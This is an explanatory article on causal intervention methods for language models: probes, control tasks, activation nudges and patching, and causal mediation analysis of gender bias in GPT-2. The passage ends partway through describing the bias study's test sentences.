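# Causal interventions on neural language models: diagnostic classifiers, gender-bias mediation and amnesic probing

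## What a probe shows about a language model, and what it leaves open

Causal interventions on neural language models are experiments that test which information inside a model affects its output. Researchers change the model's internal state while it processes a text and measure how the output changes. These experiments grew out of an older technique called probing. A probe, or diagnostic classifier, is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, from the numbers a language model computes while processing that text. If a probe can do this, the property is decodable. A probe alone cannot show whether the model uses the property, meaning that its output depends on the model's encoding of the property.

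### Language models and their parts

A language model assigns probabilities to words. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, predicts the next word from the words before it. For example, after *The keys to the cabinet*, it should give *are* a higher probability than *is*. BERT, which Google released in 2018, predicts masked words, which are replaced by a blank, from the text on both sides. Both models work with tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Training on a very large amount of text adjusts a model's numerical weights to make the words that occur in the text more probable. The text has no labels marking which nouns are plural. If the model represents grammatical number, it does so because number helped with prediction, or as a by-product of something else that did.

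For each word, the model computes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and recomputes it in a series of stages called layers. The vector for a word at a given layer is an activation, also called a hidden state or representation. A neuron is a unit that produces one number in such a vector. A final step turns the last layer's activations into word probabilities.

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) goes through a sentence one word at a time and carries a running state forward, so anything it needs from the start of the sentence has to survive in that state until the end. A Transformer, the design behind GPT-2, BERT and most current language models, can handle all the words of a text in parallel. Its attention heads move information from one word's position to another's, and a small feed-forward network (MLP) in each layer then transforms the activation at each position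 separately. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of one layer as a sum:

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP(h′_ℓ)

Here h_{ℓ−1} is the activation that enters layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the activation after the attention heads have added their output. Each layer adds its output to the activation it receives. Information from an early layer can therefore remain decodable near the end of the network even if no component in between has used it, which is one reason why decoding information with a probe does not show that the model uses it.

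### Subject-verb agreement as a test case

Several of the experiments rely on the rule that an English present-tense verb agrees in number with its subject, as in *the boy locks* and *the boys lock*. In *the boy with the keys locks the door*, the noun nearest the verb is plural, but the verb must agree with *boy*. A noun like *keys*, which stands between the subject and the verb and differs in number from the subject, is called an attractor. A model that matched the verb to the most recent noun would do well on most sentences but fail whenever that noun was an attractor.

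Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, turned this into a standard test. They cut Wikipedia sentences off just before a present-tense verb and trained a small LSTM to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. The network was wrong in only 0.83 percent of all cases, but most cases were easy. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the error rate rose to 6.5 percent for singular subjects and 5.4 percent for plural ones, and with four attractors it reached 17.6 percent. A comparison network given only each sentence's common nouns got 46.4 percent of the attractor cases wrong, so the full network must have drawn on more than the order of the nouns.

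That LSTM was explicitly trained on number. Linzen and colleagues also tested a model trained only to predict the next word, and it did worse than chance on the harder sentences. But according to the review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), Gulordava and colleagues found in 2018 that LSTMs trained only on next-word prediction had high agreement accuracy in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. They gave the model the start of a sentence and compared the probabilities of the two verb forms, such as *locks* and *lock*. Researchers can make the same comparison before and after an intervention, so agreement is convenient for experiments on a model's internals.

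Attractors still cause errors in current models. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, tested two Qwen3-VL models, which process images as well as text, on sentences with up to three attractors. Accuracy fell as the number of attractors rose, but it stayed above chance even for invented nouns whose number the models could only have learned from pictures. The effect also depends on the measure. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) reports no general attraction effect in grammatical sentences. In ungrammatical sentences with a singular subject, however, a plural attractor lowered the surprisal of the incorrect plural verb by 2.4 bits, making it roughly five times as probable.

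### How a probe works

To build a probe for number, a researcher runs a large set of sentences through the language model, stores the activation of each subject noun at some chosen layer, and labels it singular or plural. The language model's own weights stay fixed throughout. The probe is often a logistic classifier:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In this formula, h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and p is the probability that the probe assigns to "plural". The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its counterpart in w and adds up the results. The sigmoid function then converts the total to a number between 0 and 1.

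Suppose activations have only three numbers, and the trained probe has w = (1.5, −1.0, 0.4) and b = −0.6. For a noun with activation h = (0.8, −1.2, 0.5), w·h is 1.2 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 2.6. Adding b gives 2.0, and sigmoid(2.0) is about 0.88, so the probe predicts plural. For a noun with h = (−0.4, 0.9, 0.5), the total is −1.9 and p is about 0.13, so the probe predicts singular.

Training adjusts w and b to reduce the probe's average penalty on labelled examples. The penalty for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct label. For the noun with p = 0.88, the penalty is about 0.13 if the noun is plural and about 2.13 if it is singular. An optimisation procedure changes w and b in small steps until the average penalty stops falling. The researcher then measures accuracy on sentences not used in training, preferably with different nouns. If half the test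 nouns are plural, guessing gives 50 percent accuracy.

Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe's output depends only on how far an activation extends along it. Researchers can therefore use the probe to intervene on an activation, either by pushing it along that direction or by deleting its component along that direction. Probes for properties with more than two values have one such set of weights per value. Some researchers also use MLP probes, which add a hidden layer between the activation and the prediction and can detect patterns that no single direction captures.

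### Control tasks: what the probe may have learned by itself

A probe may achieve high accuracy because it learned the task from its own training data, rather than because the activation already encoded the answer. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, the probe has to label each word as a noun, verb, preposition and so on. Even if the activation only identifies the word, the probe can memorise that *the* is a determiner and *dog* is a noun, and still score well.

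Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so *dog* might count as a preposition in every sentence. These labels have no linguistic content, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. They trained the same types of probe on the real tags and on the random ones, using activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model with two LSTM layers. The results for layer 1 were as follows.

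| Probe | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have almost the same accuracy on real tags, but the large MLP probe does much better than the others on random tags. Its 97.3 percent accuracy on real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because a probe with that much capacity could have reached a high score by memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units barely reduced accuracy on the real task and removed much of the capacity to memorise. Dropout, then the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help.

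Control tasks can also change the ranking of layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's layer 1 than on layer 2 (97.2 against 96.6 percent), and earlier studies had concluded that layer 1 represents parts of speech better. But the accuracy gap between real and random tags was larger for layer 2 (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the input. Raw accuracy also calls for caution because the linear probe still reached 96.3 percent when they replaced ELMo's trained layers with an untrained, randomly weighted LSTM and kept the word vectors underneath.

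*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to how Hewitt and Liang build them. In real language *love* is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the ideal way to solve the task is to memorise each word's label. Control accuracy therefore measures how well a probe can memorise, and it would not detect a probe that worked out a word's category from traces of its neighbours. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea of controls to probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which predict whether an activation from a chain of reasoning will yield a success when patched into another run. Success is more common early in the chain, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control probes are therefore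 trained on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes at the layers of main interest beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Properties that a model encodes and does not need

A good control task can establish that the information comes from the activation rather than the probe, but not whether the model uses that information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training models on a task for which a property was useless and then probing for that property.

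Their task was natural language inference: given two sentences, decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They selected the 69,652 of the MultiNLI dataset's 392,702 training pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. Tense never varies in this subset, so it cannot help distinguish the answers. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equally large random sample of the full dataset, where tense does vary. They also made a similar subset in which every subject was singular, and another in which every direct object was singular.

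Probe accuracy hardly changed with the network's training data. When a network that averaged the states of a bidirectional LSTM was trained only on past-tense pairs, a probe recovered tense with 82.79 percent accuracy, compared with 82.93 percent when the network was trained on the mixed sample. The corresponding figures were 78.81 and 79.53 percent for the number of the subject, and 75.48 and 76.11 percent for the number of the object. Guessing would give 50 percent in each case.

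One possible source of the unneeded information is the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on large amounts of text and which already contained a good deal about tense and number. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, probe accuracy on tense for the same type of network, trained on the full dataset, dropped from 82.48 to 61.4 percent. Much of what a probe finds in a model may thus come from earlier training. Not all of it did here, though, since probes on networks with random starting vectors still recovered tense at 63.07 percent from the past-tense network and 63.75 percent from its counterpart.

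The past-tense sentences were selected automatically, and the selection agreed with the labels of an existing benchmark 89.37 percent of the time, so some present-tense sentences were presumably included. A synthetic experiment avoids that problem. The network had to decide whether two strings of the letters *a* and *b* began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a *c*, which was irrelevant to the answer, at a random place in half of the strings. A probe could still detect the *c* from the network's activations well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this irrelevant information, which suggests that networks with spare capacity do not discard it. Since modern language models are many thousands of times larger than these networks, and their training task rewards attention to almost everything in a text, we should expect them to encode much that is irrelevant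 to any particular output.

Ravichander and colleagues consider a failed probe potentially more informative than a successful one, but a failure is still limited evidence. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tried to decode from a model's activations which of the paths it had not chosen would have continued. In the best-controlled condition, accuracy was only 0.521, where guessing would give 0.5. Sion does not conclude that the information was absent, because the result applies only to the probe and activations tested. Another type of probe, or another layer, might have succeeded.

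### A correct answer in the activations and a wrong one in the output

In the cases so far, the unused property was irrelevant to the task, but Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) found the same gap between what a model encodes and what it uses for information the task required. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, they gave Qwen2.5-3B, a Transformer with about three billion weights, prompts that assign a word to each of two keys and then ask for one of the words. A prompt might begin with KEY1 = [apple], continue with 256 tokens of filler, set KEY2 = [banana], add more filler, and end with the question "What is KEY1?" and an open bracket for the model to complete. The filler repeated the competing word, in this case "banana", a dozen times.

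The model gave the right word in 20.0 percent of 800 trials. In 64.1 percent of its errors, it named one of about 50 other candidate words. Karim and colleagues trained a linear probe on half of the trials to predict the correct word from the last-layer activation at the point where the model had to answer, and tested it on the other half. On trials where the model had named a wrong candidate, the probe identified the right one with an accuracy of 0.739, compared with roughly 0.02 for guessing. The same type of probe scored 0.019 at the input layer, where the vector for the open bracket contains nothing about the earlier text. A regularity in the answers themselves is therefore unlikely to explain the probe's accuracy at the last layer.

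The figure is the most favourable of four. With 512 tokens of filler, where the model never answered correctly, the probe reached 0.390. In a variant that gives one key three successive values and asks for the first, it reached 0.354 and 0.124 at the two distances. Karim and colleagues describe the information as "present but not used", which is fair for the final answer. But an error does not rule out a causal effect, because the encoding may still have made the correct word more likely. Testing this would require changing the encoding and measuring that word's probability.

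### Interventions, necessity and sufficiency

An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or an activation, after which the rest of the model runs as usual. Interventions on activations fall into three groups. A nudge pushes an activation along a direction found by a probe, for instance toward "plural". Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) did this in *Under the Hood* to an LSTM as it processed difficult agreement sentences. A swap replaces an activation with the one the same component computed for another input, such as the same sentence with *boys* in place of *boy*. A removal edits an activation so that a probe can no longer recover a given property, and amnesic probing measures how this changes the model's behaviour.

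These operations support different conclusions. Barez and colleagues define a component as necessary for a behaviour if removing the component removes the behaviour, and as sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. In practice, researchers test sufficiency by taking a run that lacks the information and inserting an activation that carries it. The same definitions apply to a property that an activation encodes.

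Removing a property from a model's activations tests whether the model needs it. If a model stops getting agreement right once grammatical number is removed, it apparently needed that encoding, provided that the edit did not damage anything else. If performance holds up, Ravichander and colleagues conclude that the model did not need the property. Barez and colleagues point out that the model may still have used it, because a second copy elsewhere in the network, or another route to the answer, can make up for the loss.

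Swaps mainly test sufficiency. If an activation from the sentence about *boys*, placed into the run on the sentence about *boy*, makes the model prefer *lock* to *locks*, then that activation is enough to change the verb, given the rest of the model as it is. A swap can also provide evidence about necessity if the incoming activation lacks the relevant information, because it then works like a removal.

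A nudge gives weaker evidence than a swap, though of the same kind. If moving an activation along a direction changes the output, then the model can respond to that direction, but this doesn't establish how much the model depends on it without intervention. The researcher chooses the size of the nudge, and the resulting activation may be unlike any the model computes for real text. The nudge may also change the output through pathways that play no part in processing ordinary sentences.

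Even in a very simple model, a component can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary for it. Suppose two attention heads both carry the subject's grammatical number to the verb, and either alone is sufficient for correct agreement. Removing number from one head would leave agreement intact, so a researcher who tested the heads one at a time would find that neither was necessary.

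## Correcting verb agreement in an LSTM with a diagnostic classifier

Diagnostic classification began as a way to study how networks do arithmetic. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers'*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained a small recurrent network to evaluate expressions such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), given one symbol at a time. A network could work out each bracket separately and store the unfinished parts for later, or it could keep a running total and track whether to add or subtract the next number. These strategies require different values in memory. Just after the 3, a network that works bracket by bracket should hold −1, the value of the inner bracket, while one that keeps a running total should hold 5 − 2 + 3 = 6.

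Hupkes and colleagues trained classifiers to predict both sequences of values from the network's activations, keeping the classifiers linear so that they would read out values rather than calculate them. On expressions with nine numbers, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the true running totals but only 0.52 with the bracket values, so the researchers concluded that the network roughly follows the running-total strategy. But this evidence shows only that the running totals can be decoded from the activations. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues, including Hupkes and Zuidema, applied the method to subject-verb agreement and added an intervention to test whether the network uses the decoded information.

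### The model and the agreement test

Their model was an LSTM that Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, had trained on English Wikipedia. It has two layers of 650 units each. In each layer, an LSTM passes two vectors from one word to the next, a memory cell c and a hidden activation h, and updates them as follows:

c_t = f_t ∘ c_{t−1} + i_t ∘ c̃_t

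h_t = o_t ∘ tanh(c_t)

Here t is the position of the word, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gates f, i and o are vectors of values between 0 and 1. The forget gate f determines how much of the old memory is kept, the input gate i determines how much of the new candidate content c̃ is added, and the output gate o determines how much of the memory passes into h. Each of the two layers has c, h and three gates, so grammatical number might be decodable from any of ten components.

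The agreement test also comes from Gulordava and colleagues. It contains 41 sentences from a corpus, each with at least three words between the verb and the earlier word that reveals its number. They made nine nonsense variants of each sentence by replacing the content words with random words of the same grammatical form. For example, *It presents the case for marriage equality and states* became *It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds*. In the variants, the model cannot rely on meaning, such as the fact that dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not. The model passes if it gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one.

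On this test, Giulianelli and colleagues measured 78.1 percent accuracy on the original sentences and 70.7 percent on the nonsense ones. Always choosing the verb form that is more common in the training text would give 65.9 and 42.5 percent. Gulordava and colleagues had reported higher scores of 81.0 and 74.1 percent. Giulianelli and colleagues had no explanation for the difference, but the earlier figures are averages over five models, and a single model may well fall a few points below that average.

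### Where number was decodable

Giulianelli and colleagues trained the probes on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences with five words between subject and verb. They labelled the activations at every word by whether the main verb was singular or plural, and trained one probe for each of the ten components. They tested the probes separately on sentences where the LSTM gave the correct verb form a higher probability and on sentences where it gave the wrong form a higher probability. The accuracies below are averages over all word positions, and guessing would give 0.50.

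| Component | First layer, LSTM right | First layer, LSTM wrong | Second layer, LSTM right | Second layer, LSTM wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden activation | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Memory cell | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Forget gate | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Input gate | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Output gate | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

Number was easiest to decode from the second layer, especially from its memory cell and hidden activation. Accuracy was highest around the subject and the verb, and lower in between. It was above chance even before the subject appeared. Hupkes (2020) suggests in *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing* that this is because earlier words can indicate the number, as *a* does for a singular noun.

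The probes decoded grammatical number much less accurately from every component of the LSTM when it went on to choose the wrong verb. Hupkes takes this gap as a sign that the probes found information the model uses. The gap is suggestive, but a rare noun or a convoluted sentence could make both the probe and the LSTM fail for separate reasons. Not all models show this gap, either. According to *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018), an LSTM that predicted Basque word endings still encoded much of the information it needed when it predicted the wrong ending.

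### Tracing errors back to the subject

To find out when the encoding goes wrong, Giulianelli and colleagues chose sentences with the subject at position 0, an attractor at position 3 and the verb at position 6. They trained a probe for each position and tested it at all positions. The resulting grid of accuracies is a temporal generalisation matrix, a tool from neuroscience. Its diagonal shows how well each probe does at the position it was trained on. If accuracy is high only on the diagonal, number is decodable throughout but its encoding keeps changing. A square block of high accuracies means the encoding stays much the same over several positions. *Ensemble representations reveal distinct neural coding of visual working memory* interprets recordings of human brain activity in the same way.

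For sentences the LSTM got right, the matrix for the second layer's memory cell had such a block from position 1 to position 5. Probes trained at the subject or the verb did poorly at other positions. The LSTM therefore seems to encode number in one way at the subject and in another, fairly stable way between subject and verb. The off-diagonal entries are particularly useful because the attractor always differs in number from the subject, so a probe trained after the attractor could succeed by detecting the attractor's number and reversing it. A probe trained at position 1 cannot have learned to do this, so its success at positions 4 and 5 is better evidence that the LSTM still encodes the subject's number there.

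For sentences the LSTM got wrong, the diagnostic classifier's accuracy was already lower at positions 0 and 1, before any attractor had appeared. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that an important part of the problem lies in how the LSTM encodes number at the subject. After the attractor, at positions 4 and 5, accuracy fell below chance, which suggests that the activations now encode the attractor's number. Giulianelli and colleagues describe these activations as no longer containing information about number, but a classifier with no information would be right about half the time.

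Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, examined the same trained LSTM unit by unit and found a likely source of this reversal. Two units in the second layer, one for singular subjects and one for plural ones, carry the subject's number across intervening nouns. Ten others track the number of the most recent noun. They also noticed, without measuring it formally, that the two long-distance units almost always favour the right verb even when the LSTM as a whole chooses the wrong one. If so, many errors arise because the recent-noun units outweigh a correct signal, and poor encoding at the subject can be only part of the explanation.

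### The intervention, step by step

If a poor encoding at the subject contributes to the wrong verb, improving the encoding should improve the choice of verb. To test this, Giulianelli and colleagues trained four probes, one for the hidden activation and one for the memory cell in each of the LSTM's two layers. They ran the LSTM on a test sentence, stopped it just after the subject, and had the probes predict the verb's number from the current activations. They computed the gradient of each probe's error with respect to its activation, which is the direction that increases the error fastest. They then moved the activation in the opposite direction, with a step size of 0.5, and let the LSTM process the rest of the sentence.

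For a logistic probe with the penalty described earlier, the gradient is (p − y)w, where p is the predicted probability of "plural" and y is 1 for plural and 0 for singular. The new activation is therefore:

h_new = h − 0.5(p − y)w

Suppose the subject is plural but the probe gives p = 0.3. Then p − y is −0.7, and the activation moves by 0.35w. With the weights from the earlier example, w = (1.5, −1.0, 0.4), this shift is (0.525, −0.35, 0.14) and raises w·h by 0.35 times the sum of the squared weights, or about 1.19. The probe's prediction rises from 0.3 to about 0.59. If the probe had already given p = 0.95, the activation would have moved by only 0.025w. The intervention thus makes its largest changes where the probe's prediction is furthest from the correct number. As *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (2022) points out, later methods repeat such updates until the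 probe gives the desired output, whereas Giulianelli and colleagues made only one.

One of the paper's examples begins *An official estimate issued in 2003* and continues with *suggests*. The paper calls the scores below "perplexities", but they are negative, so they are presumably log-probabilities, and a score closer to zero means a more probable word.

| | issued | in | 2003 | suggests | suggest |
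|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without intervention | −8.472 | −1.243 | −3.951 | −5.753 | −5.698 |
| With intervention | −8.472 | −1.268 | −3.970 | −5.691 | −6.436 |

Without the intervention, the LSTM gave *suggest* a slightly higher probability than *suggests*, even though the sentence has no plural noun that could explain the error. With the intervention, *suggests* became about twice as probable as *suggest*, assuming natural logarithms, almost entirely because the probability of the wrong form fell by about half. The scores of the words in between hardly changed. The score of *issued* did not change, presumably because the LSTM computed its prediction for that word before the intervention.

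Over the whole test, accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 percent on the 41 original sentences (from 32 to 35 correct) and from 70.7 to 75.6 percent on the 369 nonsense sentences (from 261 to 279 correct). Giulianelli and colleagues also compared perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, with and without the intervention on a small set of sentences. They report no strong differences but give no overall figures.

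### Does the result show that the LSTM uses number?

Hupkes argues that if researchers can purposely change a model's behaviour through a probe, the information the probe has learned must be causally involved in that behaviour. But an edit can change the probe's prediction without changing the model's output, as Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) point out in *What if This Modified That?*, which extends the method to nonlinear probes. In this case, the edits also changed the verb, mostly in the intended direction.

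The persistence of the change also supports Hupkes's argument. When Giulianelli and colleagues applied probes to the rest of the sentence, they could still decode number more accurately than without the intervention, and in some cases the difference grew. Some persistence is unsurprising, because an LSTM's memory cell is designed to carry its contents forward. But number also became more decodable from the gates, which the LSTM computes afresh at each word and the intervention did not change directly. Later processing must therefore have responded to the altered activations.

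Giulianelli and colleagues supplied the correct number for every sentence, so the gain in accuracy does not mean that the LSTM became better at agreement. This matters less for the causal claim, since the label only determines which way to push and the claim depends on whether the verb changes as a result. But because they always pushed toward the correct number, they tested only half of the prediction. If the LSTM uses this direction, pushing toward the wrong number should produce errors in sentences it would otherwise get right, and they report no such test. They also chose the step size of 0.5 by experiment. If they did so on the test sentences, the reported gains are somewhat too high.

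A more serious gap is the lack of a comparison with random pushes of the same size, without which we can't tell how much of the effect depends on the probe's particular direction. Where the two verb forms are nearly tied, as in the *official estimate* sentence, almost any push might reverse their order. But random pushes would not systematically favour the correct verb, and since the LSTM began with far more right answers than wrong ones, they would probably have spoiled more answers than they corrected. This makes the net gain of 18 correct answers on the nonsense sentences hard to explain by random pushes. The gain of three on the original sentences is much weaker evidence, because even if no sentence got worse, three random changes would all be improvements one time in eight.

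*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared probe directions with random ones in Transformers. For pairs such as *The author near the senators* and *The authors near the senators*, it replaced the part of the first phrase's activation along a chosen direction with the corresponding part of the second's, then measured how far the odds shifted from *is* to *are*. Across 29 grammatical tasks and nine Pythia models of different sizes, the average change in log odds was between 1.16 and 3.72 for probe directions and between 0.01 and 0.05 for random ones. In the largest model, the probe's direction changed the odds about thirtyfold, and a random direction changed them by about one percent. But the two activations usually differ very little along a random direction, so swapping that part is a smaller intervention.

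Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, made a fairer comparison, though for a different property. They shifted the activations of three current models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, toward those typical of questions the models cannot answer. They compared directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally. On questions the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently, a probe direction raised the share of "I don't know" responses by 32, 28 and 18 percentage points, while random directions raised it by 7, 9 and 1. A probe direction can therefore have a specific effect much larger than that of a general disturbance. This makes it more plausible that the 2018 result was specific too, but it cannot replace the missing control on the LSTM.

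Most of the errors also remained after the intervention. The LSTM still chose the wrong verb in 6 of the 41 original sentences and 90 of the 369 nonsense ones. A single step may have been too small to correct the encoding, and the recent-noun units could still have outweighed it later in the sentence. The method may also have been poorly suited to some test sentences. In *It presents the case for marriage equality and states*, the number of the last verb is clear from the first verb rather than from a subject noun. Judging by the scores Gulordava and colleagues report for each construction, about 16 of the 41 original sentences are of this type.

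The direction w may also not have been the best one to push. Suppose one unit encodes number plus some random variation, and another unit contains only the same variation. The best probe subtracts the second unit from the first to cancel the variation, so w is (1, −1). But singular and plural nouns differ only in the first unit, so pushing along w needlessly changes the second. In all three models Sadeghi and Becker tested, the best direction for reading truthfulness changed the models' answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as the difference between the average activations for true and false answers did, at the same level of side effects. For sentiment, the two directions worked about equally well. A weak response to a nudge may therefore reflect the chosen direction more than how much the model uses the property.

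Removing number information gives a better estimate of how much the LSTM relies on it in ordinary processing. Lakretz and colleagues did this by setting single units to zero. Without the long-distance plural unit, accuracy on sentences like *the boys near the car greet the guy* fell from 92.0 to 48.0 percent. Without the singular unit, accuracy on sentences with a singular subject and a plural attractor fell from 87.2 to 54.2 percent. They tested all 1,300 units this way, and only the removal of these two consistently brought accuracy down to around chance on the harder sentences.

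## Tracing gender bias through the neurons and attention heads of GPT-2

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. In a language model, the cause is a change to the input, the mediator is an internal component such as a neuron or an attention head, and the outcome is a change in the predicted words. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied the method to gender bias in GPT-2. Giulianelli and colleagues had moved an LSTM's activations along a direction that a probe had found, by a distance they chose themselves. Vig and colleagues instead replaced activations with ones that GPT-2 had computed for another sentence, which determines both the direction and the size of the change without a probe. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024),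 in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, credit this work with making causal methods popular among researchers who study the internals of neural networks.

### The drug and the aspirin

The definitions come from statistics. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, considers a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which may also affect the disease or make the drug stronger or weaker. The drug can therefore affect recovery both directly and through the aspirin. A trial that compares treated with untreated patients measures the total effect, which combines the two.

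One way to isolate the direct route is to give every patient the same dose of aspirin and compare the treated with the untreated. Pearl calls the result the controlled direct effect, and it can differ from one dose to another. A manufacturer may instead want to know whether the drug would still work if it no longer caused headaches. A fixed dose doesn't answer that question, because patients would still take varying amounts of aspirin for other reasons. Each patient should instead get the drug while taking only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. The resulting change in recovery is the natural direct effect, which Robins and Greenland had already defined in 1992 as the "pure" direct effect, according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015).

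The indirect effect is harder to isolate. Fixing the dose of aspirin blocks the indirect route, but fixing a variable can't block the direct one. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken if they had taken the drug. Any change in recovery must come from the aspirin, and this change is the natural indirect effect.

An ordinary trial can't make these two comparisons, because doctors can't observe how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment. Statisticians can estimate natural effects only with further assumptions, such as that no hidden factor influences both aspirin use and recovery. With a trained language model, however, researchers can run the model on *nurse*, then run it on *man* from exactly the same starting state, and they can record and overwrite every number it computes.

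In reviews published in 2020, a reviewer for the NeurIPS conference objected that a shorter version of Vig and colleagues' study had not stated such assumptions. The reviewer thought residual connections, which carry an activation past a component unchanged, might violate them. This worry seems misplaced for a language model. Hidden common causes distort conclusions about mediators that nobody has manipulated, but here the researchers set both the input and the mediator themselves, and a residual connection is just part of the direct route from input to output.

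### The bias ratio and the three effects

After *The nurse said that*, GPT-2 gives *she* a higher probability than *he*. Vig and colleagues call *she* the stereotypical candidate and *he* the anti-stereotypical one, and measure bias as the ratio between them:

y = p(anti-stereotypical candidate) / p(stereotypical candidate)

A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 means that the model follows the stereotype. For *nurse*, the probability of *he* is about 3.1 percent and that of *she* about 22.4 percent, so y is 0.14. The researchers then replace *nurse* with *man*. The probabilities become 31.5 percent for *he* and 2.4 percent for *she*, so y rises to 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. (Without the intermediate rounding it is 93.8.)

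To define the other two effects, let z be the mediator, and let y(man, z_nurse) be the ratio when the sentence contains *man* but the mediator has the value it takes for *nurse*. For one sentence, the three effects are:

total effect = y(man, z_man) / y(nurse, z_nurse) − 1

natural direct effect = y(man, z_nurse) / y(nurse, z_nurse) − 1

natural indirect effect = y(nurse, z_man) / y(nurse, z_nurse) − 1

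The change of word corresponds to the drug, and the mediator to the aspirin. Vig and colleagues divide by the original ratio because it varies so much between sentences, and they report averages over all sentences.

A large total effect does not necessarily mean a large bias. In the example, changing the word multiplies the ratio by about 95. A factor of 7.2 comes from the stereotype, since GPT-2 makes *she* 7.2 times as probable as *he* after *nurse*. The remaining factor of 13.1 arises because the model correctly predicts that a man is usually *he*. A model with no stereotype about nurses would still have a total effect of 12.1 on this sentence.

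### Copying activations between runs

To compute an indirect effect, Vig and colleagues run GPT-2 on *The man said that* and store the mediator's value. They then run it on *The nurse said that*, overwrite the mediator with the stored value, and let the model compute everything that follows. The ratio of the probabilities of *he* and *she* is y(nurse, z_man), which they compare with the ratio from a normal run on the *nurse* sentence. For a direct effect, they store the mediator's value from the *nurse* sentence and insert it into the run on the *man* sentence. Researchers now mostly call this technique activation patching, one of several names that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) list in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

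In the neuron experiments, the mediator is one or more neurons at the position of the profession word. In the attention experiments, it is a head's attention weights. For each word, a head computes weights that add up to 1 and determine how much information it takes from that word and each word before it. Vig and colleagues copy the weights for the last word of the prompt. This changes how much the head takes from each word, but the information still comes from the original sentence.

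An indirect effect tests whether a mediator is sufficient for the change, and a direct effect tests whether it is necessary for the full change. A component can be sufficient without being necessary, as when two attention heads carry the same information. Heimersheim and Nanda contrast such a circuit with one whose output depends on two components together. In the second circuit, copying in only one component has no effect, but holding either one back prevents the change. Vig and colleagues rank components by their indirect effects, so their rankings can miss a component that matters only in combination with others.

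A copied activation carries every difference between the two sentences, not only gender. *Nurse* and *man* differ in gender, but *nurse* also names a profession and suggests a hospital. A neuron with a large indirect effect must transmit some difference that changes the relative probability of *he* and *she*. That difference is probably gender in most cases, but the experiment does not isolate gender from the others.

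### The test sentences and the total effects

For the neuron experiments, Vig and colleagues combined 17 templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 short sentence openings, such as *The nurse said that* and *The nurse drove because*. They replaced stereotypically female professions with *man* and stereotypically male ones with *woman*, using public ratings collected by other researchers to classify the professions. They excluded words that are gendered by definition, such as *actress*, from the total effects.

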